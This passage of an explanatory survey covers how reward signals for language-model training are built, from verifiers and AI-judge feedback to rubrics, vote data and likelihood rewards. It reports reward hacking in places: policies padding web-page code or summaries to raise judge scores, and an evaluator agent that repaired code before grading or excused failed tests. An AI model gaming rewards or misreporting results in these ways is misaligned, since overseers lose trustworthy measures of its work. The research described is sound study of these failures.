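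In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested open-ended requests directly. They trained the base model Qwen3-4B with the same algorithm and the same number of prompts (5,000) each time, changing only which prompts and reward they used. The reward model was one of the Skywork models built by Liu and colleagues. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure how often a language-model judge prefers a model's answers to a reference model's, and AlpacaEval corrects for answer length.

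| Prompts and reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Questions from many fields, verifier | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics with a verifier helped with open-ended requests, but far less than training on chat with a reward model. More checkable questions did not close the gap. General-Reasoner-4B, an existing model trained on 46 times as many questions from many fields, scored 30.3% on AlpacaEval, while training with the reward model on just 1,000 chat prompts produced a score of 34.8%.

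Transfer in the other direction was stronger. The model trained on chat almost matched the verifier-trained model on MATH500, even though its training used no reference answers, but it did slightly worse on the hardest competition problems. This counts against a strict reading of verifier's law, since a learned reward produced most of the gain on a fully checkable task. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have learned something about correctness from its preference data. If so, that knowledge came from the earlier work of the people and models that labelled the pairs.

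Training with a verifier could also undo earlier gains. When Yin and colleagues trained their chat-trained model further on mathematics with a verifier, its AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2% to 52.2%, while its Arena-Hard score barely changed. Training on mathematics first and chat second gave the best MATH500 score of their 4-billion-parameter models, 83.2%, but only 48.8% on AlpacaEval.

The rise from 4.3% to 29.9% probably overstates what an existing assistant would gain. A base model has not yet learned to answer requests properly, and almost any training that rewards complete answers may teach it to. Tülu 3 was already an assistant when its training with verifiable rewards began, and its average scores hardly rose.

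The size of the gap also depends on the judge. When Gemini 3.8 Flash judged the same models, the AlpacaEval scores dropped to 8.9% for the model trained on mathematics with a verifier and 21.9% for the one trained on chat with a reward model. The ranking stayed the same, but both judges are language models and may share some of the reward model's preferences.

Neither study measured whether models refuse dangerous requests, give sound medical or moral advice, or behave well when unobserved. Yin and colleagues gave their models no safety training. They also tested only single answers, so their results do not show what happens when an agent takes many steps.

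## Language models as judges, with principles and rubrics

A language model can grade an essay or a piece of advice for much less than a person charges, and whenever training produces new outputs. Researchers call such judgements AI feedback. A model can compare pairs of responses to produce labels for a reward model, or it can score each of the policy's outputs directly. In both cases, developers need to know how closely the model's judgements match people's, and whether they still match after a policy has been trained to score well with that judge.

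### How a model labels a comparison

The procedure that Lee and colleagues used at Google has four steps:

1. The developer gives the judge instructions, the user's request and two candidate responses.
2. The judge writes out its reasons. The developer adds these to the prompt and reads off the probabilities that the judge assigns to "1" and "2" as the better response.
3. The developer repeats this with the responses in the opposite order and averages the two results.
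4. A reward model learns from the averaged preferences, and the policy trains against it as in RLHF.

The third step is necessary because judges favour responses in certain positions. Lee and colleagues used three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 as judges. In 56% of comparisons, the smallest chose the same position before and after the responses were swapped, so those verdicts depended on the order of the responses rather than their content. The largest did this in 18%. The largest usually favoured the first position, and the smallest almost always favoured the second.

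If a judge gives response A a probability of 0.8 when A comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, the label is $q = 0.6$. The reward model then minimises

$$-\big[q \log \sigma(\Delta) + (1-q)\log \sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

where $\Delta$ is A's score minus B's. The loss is lowest when $\sigma(\Delta) = q$, which here means a gap of only 0.41. A plain "A is better" label would keep pushing the gap wider, although the judge was close to undecided.

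Banerjee and colleagues had their judge compare each pair 32 times in random order and used the majority verdict instead of probabilities. On average, 92% of the votes on helpfulness and 88% of the votes on summaries matched the majority. This shows that the verdicts were stable but not that they were correct, because a judge that always favoured the more confident answer would be stable too. When Lee and colleagues averaged verdicts over several sampled explanations, agreement with people fell.

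### Constitutional AI and RLAIF

The idea of training on AI feedback comes from Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). Developers write a list of principles, such as that an answer should not help anyone commit a crime. A model uses these principles to criticise and revise its own answers, and developers fine-tune it on the revisions. A model also uses the principles to judge which of two answers is less harmful. Developers then train a single reward model on these judgements and on human judgements of helpfulness.

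Because that project mixed the two kinds of label, it could not show whether AI feedback can replace human feedback. Lee and colleagues tested this in work first released in 2023, which they called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). They trained one set of policies on labels from the largest PaLM 2 model and another on human labels, and paid people to rate the results:

| Verdict of the human raters | AI feedback | Human feedback |
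|---|---|---|
| Preferred its summaries to the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
| Preferred its helpful answers to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
| Rated its responses harmless | 88% | 76% |

The starting model's responses were harmless 64% of the time. Raters who compared the two trained policies directly had no significant preference in summarization or helpfulness. Correcting for length lowered the summarization figures to 59% and 61%, so the two methods remained about equal.

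The AI labels were less accurate than these results might suggest. On summaries, a reward model trained on them agreed with held-out human preferences 74% of the time, compared with 79% for one trained on human labels. The judge agreed with people on 78% of summary comparisons, and Lee and colleagues compared this with an estimated 73 to 77% agreement between people. But they tested the judge only on comparisons where the human rater was highly confident, which are presumably easier, so the judge had an advantage.

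Training on labels from a poor judge still improved the policy. The smallest PaLM 2 model agreed with people on only 63% of summary comparisons, but raters preferred the policy trained on its labels to the starting model 68% of the time. This fits the earlier point that random mistakes weaken a signal without reversing it.

Lee and colleagues also tried using the small model's scores directly as the reward. The judge assigned a probability to each score from 1 to 10, and the reward was the average score weighted by those probabilities. In 60% of comparisons, raters preferred the resulting summaries to those of the policy trained through a reward model. One likely reason is that the reward model became less accurate as the policy changed. However, direct scoring requires running the judge on every output throughout training.

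Lee and colleagues estimate that a label from a model cost less than a tenth of the $0.67 for a human comparison. The project still needed about 18,000 human ratings of the models' responses. They think trained human experts should remain the gold standard for medicine, law and employment.

### What a fixed budget buys

AI feedback is attractive mainly because the same money buys far more of it than of human feedback, so Banerjee and colleagues compared the two at equal budgets rather than equal numbers of labels. The 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, after supervised fine-tuning, wrote the synthetic conversations and posts and two candidate responses to each. Alibaba's Qwen-3-32B then chose between the responses. At commercial prices for running these models, each labeled pair cost $0.0102 for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summarization, while the researchers estimated that a human sample cost $1.30.

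| Budget | Human samples | Synthetic pairs, helpfulness | Synthetic pairs, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,150 |
| $400 | 307 | 39,200 | 20,600 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | not tested |

Nearly all the money spent on synthetic data went to judging. Writing the helpfulness conversations cost about $16, while collecting 32 votes on each pair cost $1,053 in total. With one vote per pair, the whole set of 105,000 pairs would have cost roughly $50.

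They trained three base models, Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, first by supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses and then by DPO on the preference pairs. Another model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, compared the trained models' responses with reference answers.

Synthetic data produced most of its benefit within the first few hundred dollars of spending. After that, the helpfulness win rate levelled off for two of the models. Olmo's fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at the $1,000 budget, while the share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that each new example added little because one small generator wrote all of them and one judge labelled them.

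Human data became competitive on helpfulness only at $13,000, where it beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo. In summarization, human data never matched synthetic data. Llama's win rate was 59% with $13,000 of human data and at best 72% with synthetic data.

Combining human and synthetic data did not help either. Banerjee and colleagues divided $13,000 between the two, spending 95 to 99% on human data. Synthetic data is so much cheaper that even the 99% split contains about 9,900 human samples and 12,700 synthetic pairs for helpfulness. In summarization, Llama's win rate with these mixtures was between 52% and 56%, worse than with either source alone. Lee and colleagues had also found no gain from training a reward model on both kinds of label.

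Human data varied greatly in quality, too. One dataset takes its preferences from votes on Reddit comments, and training on it made all three models less helpful. Lee and colleagues also got no meaningful improvement from this dataset after correcting for length.

### How well the result holds up

A language model decided every win in this study. Two of the authors also labelled 50 comparisons per task. They agreed with the model 72% and 76% of the time on helpfulness, and 78% and 66% of the time on summaries. Each figure could be off by about 12 percentage points.

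Random errors by the evaluating judge would shrink the difference between human and synthetic data rather than create it. A preference shared by that judge and the model that labelled the synthetic pairs would be more serious, though this is less likely because the two come from different companies. The evaluating judge also rated models trained on human data as more helpful once there was enough of that data, so it does not always prefer the synthetic style.

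The summarization result is more doubtful. The judge had instructions to put format and conciseness first, and to consider coverage and accuracy only if both summaries passed on those points. Models trained on synthetic data wrote summaries averaging 92 tokens, compared with 213 for models trained on human data. A short summary that leaves something out could therefore beat a longer one that covers it. Many readers would agree with that verdict, but different instructions might have made the result closer.

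The price ratio is also an estimate, and $1.30 is probably too high for a plain comparison. Banerjee and colleagues checked prices from $1.00 to $1.60 and found the same pattern, but the Skywork project estimated as little as $0.10 per comparison. At that price, 10,000 human samples cost $1,000, and human data would give better helpfulness results for two of the three models within the largest shared budget. Synthetic data would still be the better purchase at $200.

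The one-cent price of a synthetic pair leaves out the cost of earlier training data. The generator was already an assistant, so its pairs passed on the benefit of data that somebody else had paid for. A developer with access to such models doesn't have to pay for that data again, but the cheap labels still depend on others having bought expensive ones. The study also covers only everyday requests and short posts, which a general-purpose judge can probably assess, so it doesn't show whether a model can judge tax advice.

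### Rubric rewards

A judge that only has to say which answer is better may apply different standards each time. A rubric makes the standard explicit. If criterion $j$ has weight $w_j$, and $c_j$ is 1 when the judge finds that answer $y$ meets it and 0 otherwise, a common form of the reward is

$$R(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Consider a user who asks whether her father, who takes the blood thinner warfarin, can take ibuprofen for a sore back. An expert might write these four criteria:

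| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding | 5 | no | yes |
| Advises asking a doctor or pharmacist first | 2 | yes | yes |
| Names another painkiller to ask about | 2 | yes | no |
| Uses plain language | 1 | yes | no |
| Reward | | 0.5 | 0.7 |

With equal weights, A would win by 0.75 to 0.5, even though A never mentions the danger. The weights therefore contain much of the expert's judgement.

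*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that a verifiable reward is a special case of a rubric, with a single criterion of weight 1 that a program checks against a known answer. Rubrics can also be used to judge work on several aspects, some of them subjective.

Rubrics also give partial credit. If all eight answers in a GRPO group omit the bleeding warning, a pass-or-fail check gives the policy nothing to learn from, but a rubric can still distinguish an answer that refers the user to a pharmacist from one that doesn't. However, GRPO can amplify trivial differences in rubric scores. If four answers score 0.70 and four score 0.72, dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of -1 and +1, the same as if four had scored 0 and four had scored 1. If the 0.02 difference comes only from a quirk of the judge, training reinforces that quirk as strongly as it would a real difference in quality.

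Rubrics can supplement verifiable rewards as well as replace them. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes a project that used verifiable rewards for questions with a definite answer and rubric rewards for open-ended ones, and did better with both than with either alone. Another project used rubrics to penalise faulty steps in mathematical reasoning that a check of the final answer would have missed. In these cases each signal measures something the other can't, whereas the mixtures of human and synthetic labels combined two judgments on the same kind of question.

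### The cost of writing the criteria

With a rubric, experts specify in advance what a good answer contains instead of grading answers themselves. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature based on interviews with more than 30 workers, describes this work at Mercor and similar companies. On one project, hundreds of people wrote questions a user might ask, then an ideal answer to each, then a detailed list of what made it ideal. Each task took hours. Other workers graded the rubrics, and others applied them to chatbots' answers. The feature puts AI companies' total spending on such professional standards in the billions of dollars, but gives no breakdown.

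A rubric that takes eight hours to write costs $888 at the hourly rate of $111 used earlier. If it is used to grade 64 attempts in each of five training runs, it adds less than $3 to the cost of each verdict, compared with $37 for a 20-minute expert review. At the prices Banerjee and colleagues paid, each vote by the judge model on a helpfulness pair cost about a thirtieth of a cent, so checking 26 criteria separately would cost roughly one cent. Long outputs and stronger judges cost more.

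The saving disappears if a rubric takes 40 hours to write, as the tasks in Cognition's coding benchmark do, and developers use it only a few times.

Cheap rubrics may also contain less expertise than the buyer expects. One worker in the feature first had eight hours for each task, then five, then three and a half. She switched off the monitoring software and asked chatbots how to make her questions harder for them, which the company prohibits. The workers spoke anonymously and nobody measured how common this is, but it would mean that models helped set the standard used to grade other models.

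### Judging a web page by using it

*The Verification Horizon* shows both the value and the limits of a rubric for work that people judge mostly by looking at it. The Qwen Team graded web pages from eight models on 671 tasks. The tasks averaged 26 criteria each, covering function, content, layout and the like. The judge saw the source code and screenshots.

The two judge models ranked the eight models in an order close to the human ranking, with rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.905, where 1 means identical order. But when comparing two pages, the judges agreed with people only 34 to 41% of the time, and the judge with the higher rank correlation agreed less often. Ties probably account for some of the disagreement, since without them random guessing would match people about half the time.

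These results are compatible because a ranking averages over hundreds of tasks. A judge that picked the better page 55% of the time, with independent mistakes, would still rank two models correctly over 671 tasks more than 99% of the time. A reward, however, has to work on individual pages. Training also averages over many prompts, so random mistakes partly cancel out, but a consistent preference for an irrelevant feature does not.

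When the Qwen Team used language models as judges in reinforcement learning, the policy learned to raise its scores by writing longer and longer styling and script code, but the web pages did not improve to match.

They then built a judge that tries the page out:

1. A planner reads a description of the page and writes a complete list of actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a form.
2. A program carries out the actions in a live browser and records what happens.
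3. A judge compares frames from the recording, together with the source code, with the rubric.

Writing the whole list of actions at once takes less computation than choosing each action after seeing the last result, and it prevents one bad choice from leading to others. But a planner that can't react may miss faults that appear only after an unexpected response. Training with the interactive judge as the reward led to higher test scores than training with either of the two judges that didn't use the page. Extra code earns no reward if a button still doesn't work, and the length of the code stayed stable during training.

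The Qwen Team also had a model write four versions of each page and fine-tuned it on the versions this judge selected. The model's score in a human evaluation rose from 78 before fine-tuning to 84 after. Because the baseline is the model without this fine-tuning, some of the gain may come from the additional training rather than the judge's choices.

### An agent that grades whole projects

A request for a complete software project leaves so much open that nobody can write all the tests in advance, so the Qwen Team used an evaluator agent. It turns the request into a checklist, inspects and runs the code, and gives an overall score. The team compared these scores with results from the original projects' test suites on 104 tasks, using up to four attempts at each task.

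The first versions of the evaluator made mistakes that human reviewers also make. The evaluator read code without running it, or tested separate functions without checking that the whole program started. Sometimes it repaired the code before grading it, or excused failed tests. The team changed the instructions to forbid each fault in turn, and the share of tasks on which the evaluator picked the best attempt rose from 58% to 67%. A further version, with long lists of forbidden commands, lowered the share to 60%, so a more detailed rubric isn't always better.

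The choice of model mattered as much. With the same instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 picked the best attempt 70% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 55%. Even Opus graded leniently. The projects it rated 8 or higher, which its instructions define as a pass, averaged only 0.615 on the original tests.

To see whether the evaluator helped training, the team fine-tuned a smaller Qwen model on projects written by a stronger one:

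| Training data | Trajectories | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.41 |
| Chosen at random | 9,139 | 21.61 |
| Rated 8 or higher by the evaluator | 9,139 | 23.52 |
| Everything, without the evaluator | 19,050 | 24.75 |

With the amount of training data held equal, the evaluator's selection raised the score by 1.9 points. Training on all the data raised it further but took more computing. The 1.9-point gain is also less certain than it appears, because the score of the model trained on all the data fell by 2 points and then rose by 3.6 between successive checkpoints.

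### Biases that more votes do not remove

Swapping the order of responses removes most of the effect of position, but neither swapping nor repeated voting corrects a judge that consistently rewards the wrong thing. Adding people to a human panel doesn't correct that kind of error either. The Qwen Team's two rubric judges ranked the eight models almost identically, yet both disagreed with people on most individual comparisons. Because the two judges come from the same model family, their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

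A judge's preference for longer answers is harmful because a policy can so easily produce longer text. If the answers in a group are equally good and the judge scores the longer ones slightly higher, the policy learns only to write longer answers from that group. Developers can adjust for length when they measure the result, as Lee and colleagues did, but this doesn't change what the policy has learned. Lee and colleagues suggest adding a term to training that keeps the policies' outputs similar in length. With the interactive web judge, the reward depends instead on something that extra text can't supply.

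Some exploits are easy to fix. In Lee and colleagues' summarization experiments, policies trained on human feedback and policies trained on AI feedback both learned to end summaries with stray full stops and spaces. The team used a program to delete these before showing the summaries to people. A habit such as sounding more certain than the evidence allows would be much harder to remove.

A judge from a different model family can catch some errors that the training judge misses. It will not catch a bias that most language models share, perhaps because they learned from similar text, so developers still need an independent check by people. This check can be inexpensive, since 2,000 comparisons at $0.67 each cost $1,340.

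### Using a few human labels to guide many automatic ones

Adding human labels to a pile of synthetic ones did not help in the experiments above. Liu and colleagues used human labels differently when they built the Skywork reward models, to decide which automatic labels to trust. Their first stage went through eight rounds, each with the same steps:

1. People verify a small set of pairs.
2. A reward model trains on pairs that language models have labelled, and the team tests it on the human-verified set.
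3. For each verified pair, a program retrieves similar unlabelled pairs. It takes eight if the reward model got the verified pair wrong, and fewer the more confidently the reward model got it right.
4. Several language models label the new pairs by vote. Their prompt includes the most similar human-verified examples.

A second stage applied the result to tens of millions of public pairs without further human work. It kept a pair only if the existing label matched the output of a separate reward model, trained only on the human-verified pairs, and that of either the language-model judges or the best reward model from the first stage. The whole process kept 26 million of 40 million pairs. Reversing the labels of discarded pairs and adding them back improved the reward models further, which suggests that many of those labels had been wrong.

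In tests on the first round, filtering with language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by only 0.1 points. Showing the judges similar human-verified examples added another 0.9 points. Human filtering raised the score by 2.3 points.

But people were not reliably better than models. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had notes on what a good answer to the request would need, and 3.2 when they could use search engines and chatbots as well. Each setup used a different subset of pairs, but the subsets differed in quality by at most 0.6 points. Much of the value of human judgement here came from having the time and tools to check the responses.

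The resulting models were also less biased toward polished style. One benchmark includes pairs in which the worse answer has the more impressive presentation. An earlier reward model with 70 billion parameters chose correctly on 54% of these pairs, compared with 92% when the better answer was also the more impressively presented. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model built on Llama scored 86.5% and 97%, respectively. The smallest Skywork model, with 0.6 billion parameters, was trained on the same curated data but scored only 55% on the difficult pairs.

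## Computing a training signal from existing text

With a model judge or a rubric, each new output still has to be assessed, and somebody has to check that the verdicts are sound. People have already written an enormous amount of text that contains judgements, worked answers and descriptions of behaviour, and developers can collect it cheaply. But it was written for other purposes, so a signal computed from it may measure something other than quality.

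### Votes and edits

On the forum site Reddit, readers vote comments up or down. A comment's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, plus one (*VPO*, 2024). The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, released in 2022, contains preference pairs derived from these scores. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes it as 385,000 pairs from 18 Reddit communities, on subjects from cooking to legal advice.

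Each pair consists of two comments on the same post. The higher-scoring comment counts as preferred only if it is also the newer one. Without this rule, older comments would tend to win because readers have had longer to vote for them, according to *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024).

The rule doesn't correct for how many people saw each comment. Suppose 200 readers see an earlier comment and 10% of them upvote it, while 1,000 readers see a later one and 3% upvote it. With no downvotes, the later comment wins 31 to 21, although readers of the earlier one were more than three times as likely to upvote it.

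Banerjee and colleagues found that this dataset made their models less helpful. They suggest that Reddit scores reflect visibility, humour and community norms as well as helpfulness. The comments also aren't written like an assistant's answers, and a model fine-tuned on them picks up the forum's style. Restricting the topics and filtering by score did not make the dataset as good as higher-quality human data.

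Edits can also provide preference pairs, with the original text as the rejected version and the edited text as the preferred one. The two versions share most of their words, which isolates what the editor changed. But the pair doesn't show whether the editor corrected a mistake or just preferred another phrase, so somebody would have to check a sample.

Votes seem more useful for training a reward model, which learns to judge the comments without learning to write like them. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 800,000 pairs from each of three sites, and separately on pairs from the mathematics board of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They then tested how often it chose the better of two answers, where guessing would score about 50%:

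| Source of votes | Users' preferences between chatbots | Correct over incorrect answers | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 77.0 |
| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 69.0 |
| Stack Exchange | 62.8 | 62.1 | 84.4 |
| Stack Exchange, mathematics only | 62.9 | 62.0 | 83.3 |

Reddit votes barely helped predict users' preferences. Stack Exchange votes did best on all three tests, presumably because its readers vote more often on whether an answer solves the problem. Votes on mathematics alone worked almost as well as votes on all topics.

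Even these votes partly reflect answer length. Early in training on Stack Exchange, the reward model correctly predicted the vote on 82% of the pairs in which voters had chosen the longer answer, but only 57% of those in which they had chosen the shorter one. It relied on length more than the voters did. More data and larger models reduced the problem.

Wang and colleagues eventually used about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. With more of this data, the models kept improving at spotting deliberately flawed answers, and the largest also kept improving at recognising correct ones. But the models did not keep improving at predicting what people or GPT-4 would prefer. Wang and colleagues suspect that voters and the people who labelled the tests want different things, such as shorter or longer answers.

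Developers can combine votes with a small number of direct labels. Votes replaced some of the labelling that the 7-billion-parameter reward model needed to recognise mistakes, but little of what it needed to learn people's preferences. After fine-tuning on about 7,000 human comparisons, the model chose correctly between a good answer and a well-written but flawed one 79% of the time, or 87% if it had trained on votes first. It reached 83% with 800,000 labelled pairs and no votes. For users' preferences between chatbots, votes raised the score only from 63% to 65%, while the 800,000 labelled pairs gave 66%.

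### Reasoning that makes a known answer more likely

Much existing text contains a question and a good answer but not the reasoning that led from one to the other. Supervised fine-tuning on such text teaches the model to imitate the answer. Several recent methods instead use the answer to train the reasoning:

1. The policy reads the prompt and writes out some reasoning.
2. The training program adds the human-written answer, called the reference, after the reasoning.
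3. A language model, usually the policy itself, computes how probable each token of the reference is at that point.
4. The more probable the reasoning makes the reference, the higher the reward.

For prompt $x$, reasoning $z$ and reference $y^*$, the basic reward is

$$R(z) = \log p(y^* \mid x, z) - \log p(y^* \mid x)$$

Suppose a model is asked what year an author's copyright expires. The author died in 1950, copyright lasts 70 years after death, and the reference answer is "2020". Without reasoning, the model gives "2020" a probability of 0.05. If it reasons correctly, the probability rises to 0.80, and the reward is $\log(0.80/0.05) = 2.77$. If it mistakenly adds 50 years, the probability falls to 0.01, and the reward is $\log(0.01/0.05) = -1.61$.

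The second term is the same for every attempt at a question, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. It is still useful for telling whether the reasoning helped at all, and it matters in methods that set a threshold or cut off negative rewards.

This signal uses a fixed reference from existing text to reward reasoning that the current policy has just written. Nobody has to judge that reasoning, and computing the probabilities takes only one pass through the model. The policy also can't earn reward just by becoming more confident in its own answer, because the reward depends on its confidence in an answer that somebody else wrote.

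### VeriFree and RLPR

*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2025) introduced VeriFree, which uses the probability $p(y^* \mid x, z)$ as the reward, without the logarithm. This is the probability that the policy gives the reference answer $y^*$ after prompt $x$ and reasoning $z$. If it is 30%, the reward from a pass-or-fail check averages 0.3 over many sampled answers, while the VeriFree reward is exactly 0.3. When only one answer is correct, the two methods have the same objective, but VeriFree removes the noise from sampling an answer.

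The same probability controls how strongly the method trains the model to produce the reference answer. If the model's reasoning concludes that there are seven apples when the reference answer is six, some related methods would still train it at full strength to write "6", which could teach it to ignore its own reasoning. VeriFree gives this example little weight because the model is unlikely to write "6" after concluding that there are seven.

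Zhou and colleagues trained on about 61,000 questions from many fields. As a comparison, they used a separate language model to judge whether each answer matched the reference. These are the scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of many subjects:

| Model | Before training | Separate model as verifier | VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 33.3 | 47.0 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 47.2 | 63.0 | 63.5 |
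| Qwen3, 8 billion | 59.8 | 65.9 | 67.2 |

VeriFree did about as well as the model-based verifier, without requiring a second model to be run. But the team had kept only questions with answers shorter than seven tokens and used a larger Qwen model to remove low-quality questions.

Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, average the probabilities of the reference answer's tokens instead of multiplying them. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, raising the first to 0.05 makes the product five times larger but moves the average only from 0.54 to 0.55. One unexpected synonym therefore lowers the score much less. *RLPR* also subtracts the score that the reference gets without reasoning, treats a negative result as zero, and drops questions on which all the attempts score about the same.

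Qwen2.5-7B averaged 40.9% on seven benchmarks before training, 53.6% after RLPR, and 52.6% after training with a rule-based verifier. It averaged 49.4% with VeriFree, which Yu and colleagues reran using its original prompt because their own prompt gave worse results. RLPR had a larger advantage over the rule-based verifier on Llama 3.1 8B, with 42.3% against 38.5%.

Each team found its own method best, so the two methods need an independent comparison. Both teams did find that a reference answer can replace a separate verifier on questions with short, definite answers. *GeneralThinker* (2026) uses the log-probability of the known answer to give finer feedback than a verdict of right or wrong.

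### Why a good answer in other words scores badly

All these rewards depend on the exact wording of the reference, and the policy's own answer is never graded. If the reference is "8/5" and the policy's correct reasoning leads to "1.6", the probability of "8/5" may be low.

With longer answers, wording can affect the training signal more than reasoning does. Suppose the reasoning in one attempt is perfect, so the model gives the right conclusion a probability of 1, but the reference contains ten places where two phrasings are equally likely. The probability of the reference is then $(1/2)^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024. In another attempt, the reasoning gives the right conclusion a probability of only 1/2, but happens to use the reference's technical vocabulary, which makes five of the ten phrasings certain. The probability of the reference is then $(1/2)^{6}$, or 1 in 64. The worse reasoning makes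 the reference 16 times as probable, so training reinforces it.

Zhou and colleagues found that adding other correct forms of each answer to a set of mathematics problems improved results only slightly. Mathematics answers are short, however, and most can take only a few forms, while there are too many ways to make the same points in an essay to list them all.

Averaging the token probabilities helps with synonyms but can obscure the effect of important words. In the reference "The defendant is not liable", the word "not" reverses the verdict but has only a fifth of the weight in the average. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a 2026 survey, describes Direct Reasoning Optimization, which gives more weight to the tokens whose probabilities vary most between attempts. The survey also describes filters based on rubrics, which bring back some of the work of writing criteria.

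### What happens with long references

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, compared these rewards on two models with 3 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems with short answers and two sets of long answers, one of them made up of proofs. These are the results for Llama 3.2:

| Training | Mathematics, most likely answer | Mathematics, sampled answer | Perplexity on proofs | Reasoning before proofs (tokens) |
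|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 10.8% | 3.62 | 474 |
| Pass or fail | 42.7% | 41.4% | not listed | not listed |
| Probability (VeriFree) | 44.2% | 41.4% | 3.62 | 470 |
| Average probability (as in RLPR) | 44.0% | 38.4% | 3.05 | 9 |
| Log-probability | 43.3% | 34.7% | 3.04 | 9 |
| Fine-tuning on answers, no reasoning | 14.4% | 10.0% | 3.04 | 5 |

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about each token of the reference. A perplexity of 3 corresponds to choosing among three equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

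VeriFree's reward failed on proofs because the probability of a long text is almost zero. If a reference has 200 tokens, each with probability 0.5, the whole text has a probability of about $6 \times 10^{-61}$. Raising each token's probability to 0.51 adds about 4 to the log-probability, which is a clear improvement. The probability itself becomes about 50 times larger but is still far too small to affect training.

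The log-probability reward had only limited success on proofs. The model matched the perplexity of ordinary fine-tuning, but it almost entirely stopped reasoning, with only nine tokens left, including formatting. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that longer reasoning initially went with lower log-probabilities, which may have pushed the model towards shorter reasoning. A stronger KL penalty or a penalty for brevity could preserve the reasoning, but either made performance worse. Another team had beaten ordinary fine-tuning on long answers with a related method, after about ten times as much training.

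The comparison also doesn't establish whether the model's proofs got better. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts proofs that people wrote, and a model might improve at that while still making logical errors in its own proofs.

### Planning the next chapter of a novel

Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, had more success with long text by separating the planning from the writing. Their policy, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, reads information about a novel and writes a plan for the next chapter. A frozen copy of the original model then computes the perplexity (PPL) of the real next chapter, with and without the plan. The percentage improvement is

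$$I = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{PPL}(y^* \mid x, \text{plan})}{\text{PPL}(y^* \mid x)}\right)$$

This is the earlier reward measured per token. A plan that improves perplexity by 2% receives the full reward of 1, smaller improvements receive 0.9 or 0.5, and plans that improve it by less than 0.05% receive nothing. Even a 2% improvement adds about 40 to the log-probability of a 2,000-token chapter.

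The copy that scores the chapter is frozen, so training can raise the reward only by improving the plan, not by teaching that copy to write the chapter directly. This may be why planning persisted here while reasoning collapsed in Kwiatkowski and colleagues' experiments, though the tasks differ in other ways.

Gurung and Lapata used 30 books published in 2024 or later, with 1,004 chapters for training. People who worked in creative writing compared new chapters written for four other books. They preferred chapters based on the trained model's plans to chapters written without a plan 76.5% of the time, and to chapters based on an untrained model's plans 64.7% of the time. Each comparison had only 20 examples, each judged once, so the second figure is compatible with no difference. In early tests, readers almost always preferred the real chapters to anything the models wrote.

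Across 60 comparisons, the improvement in perplexity had a correlation of 0.33 with readers' judgements. The reward therefore contains some information about what readers like, but a developer couldn't rely on it to choose between two particular chapters.

Besides the novels, which Gurung and Lapata bought, the method needed chapter summaries from a study-guide website. One of these summaries gave the model a rough outline of what should happen next, so the model was filling in a plot that a novelist had already invented.

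### Predicting hidden text

The experiment with novels is one example of a broader approach in which developers hide part of a document and reward a model for reasoning its way to the missing part. Reinforcement pre-training, which Dong and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses much shorter passages. As Kwiatkowski and colleagues describe it, the model writes out its reasoning at particular points in a text and is rewarded for correctly predicting the next few tokens.

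A text might contain the sentence "The train left at 9:40 and took 95 minutes, so it arrived at 11:15." A program can hide the arrival time, let the policy reason, and compare its prediction with the original. The reward is verifiable, and nobody has to write an answer key. But if the program hides "coat" in "After dinner she put on her coat", the policy might just as sensibly predict shoes or glasses, so an exact match depends largely on luck.

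An exact match also shows only that the policy predicted what the author wrote. If the author had miscalculated the arrival time, a policy that calculated it correctly would get no reward.

Rewarding predictions in this way takes much more computing than ordinary pretraining, which learns from every token of a document in one pass. With eight attempts of 300 tokens each, the policy has to write 2,400 tokens to learn from a single hidden time. Developers therefore have a strong reason to select passages, for example by how predictable they are. People still have to decide which documents are accurate enough to use, and to check that the selection does not favour trivial predictions.

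### Turning documents into questions

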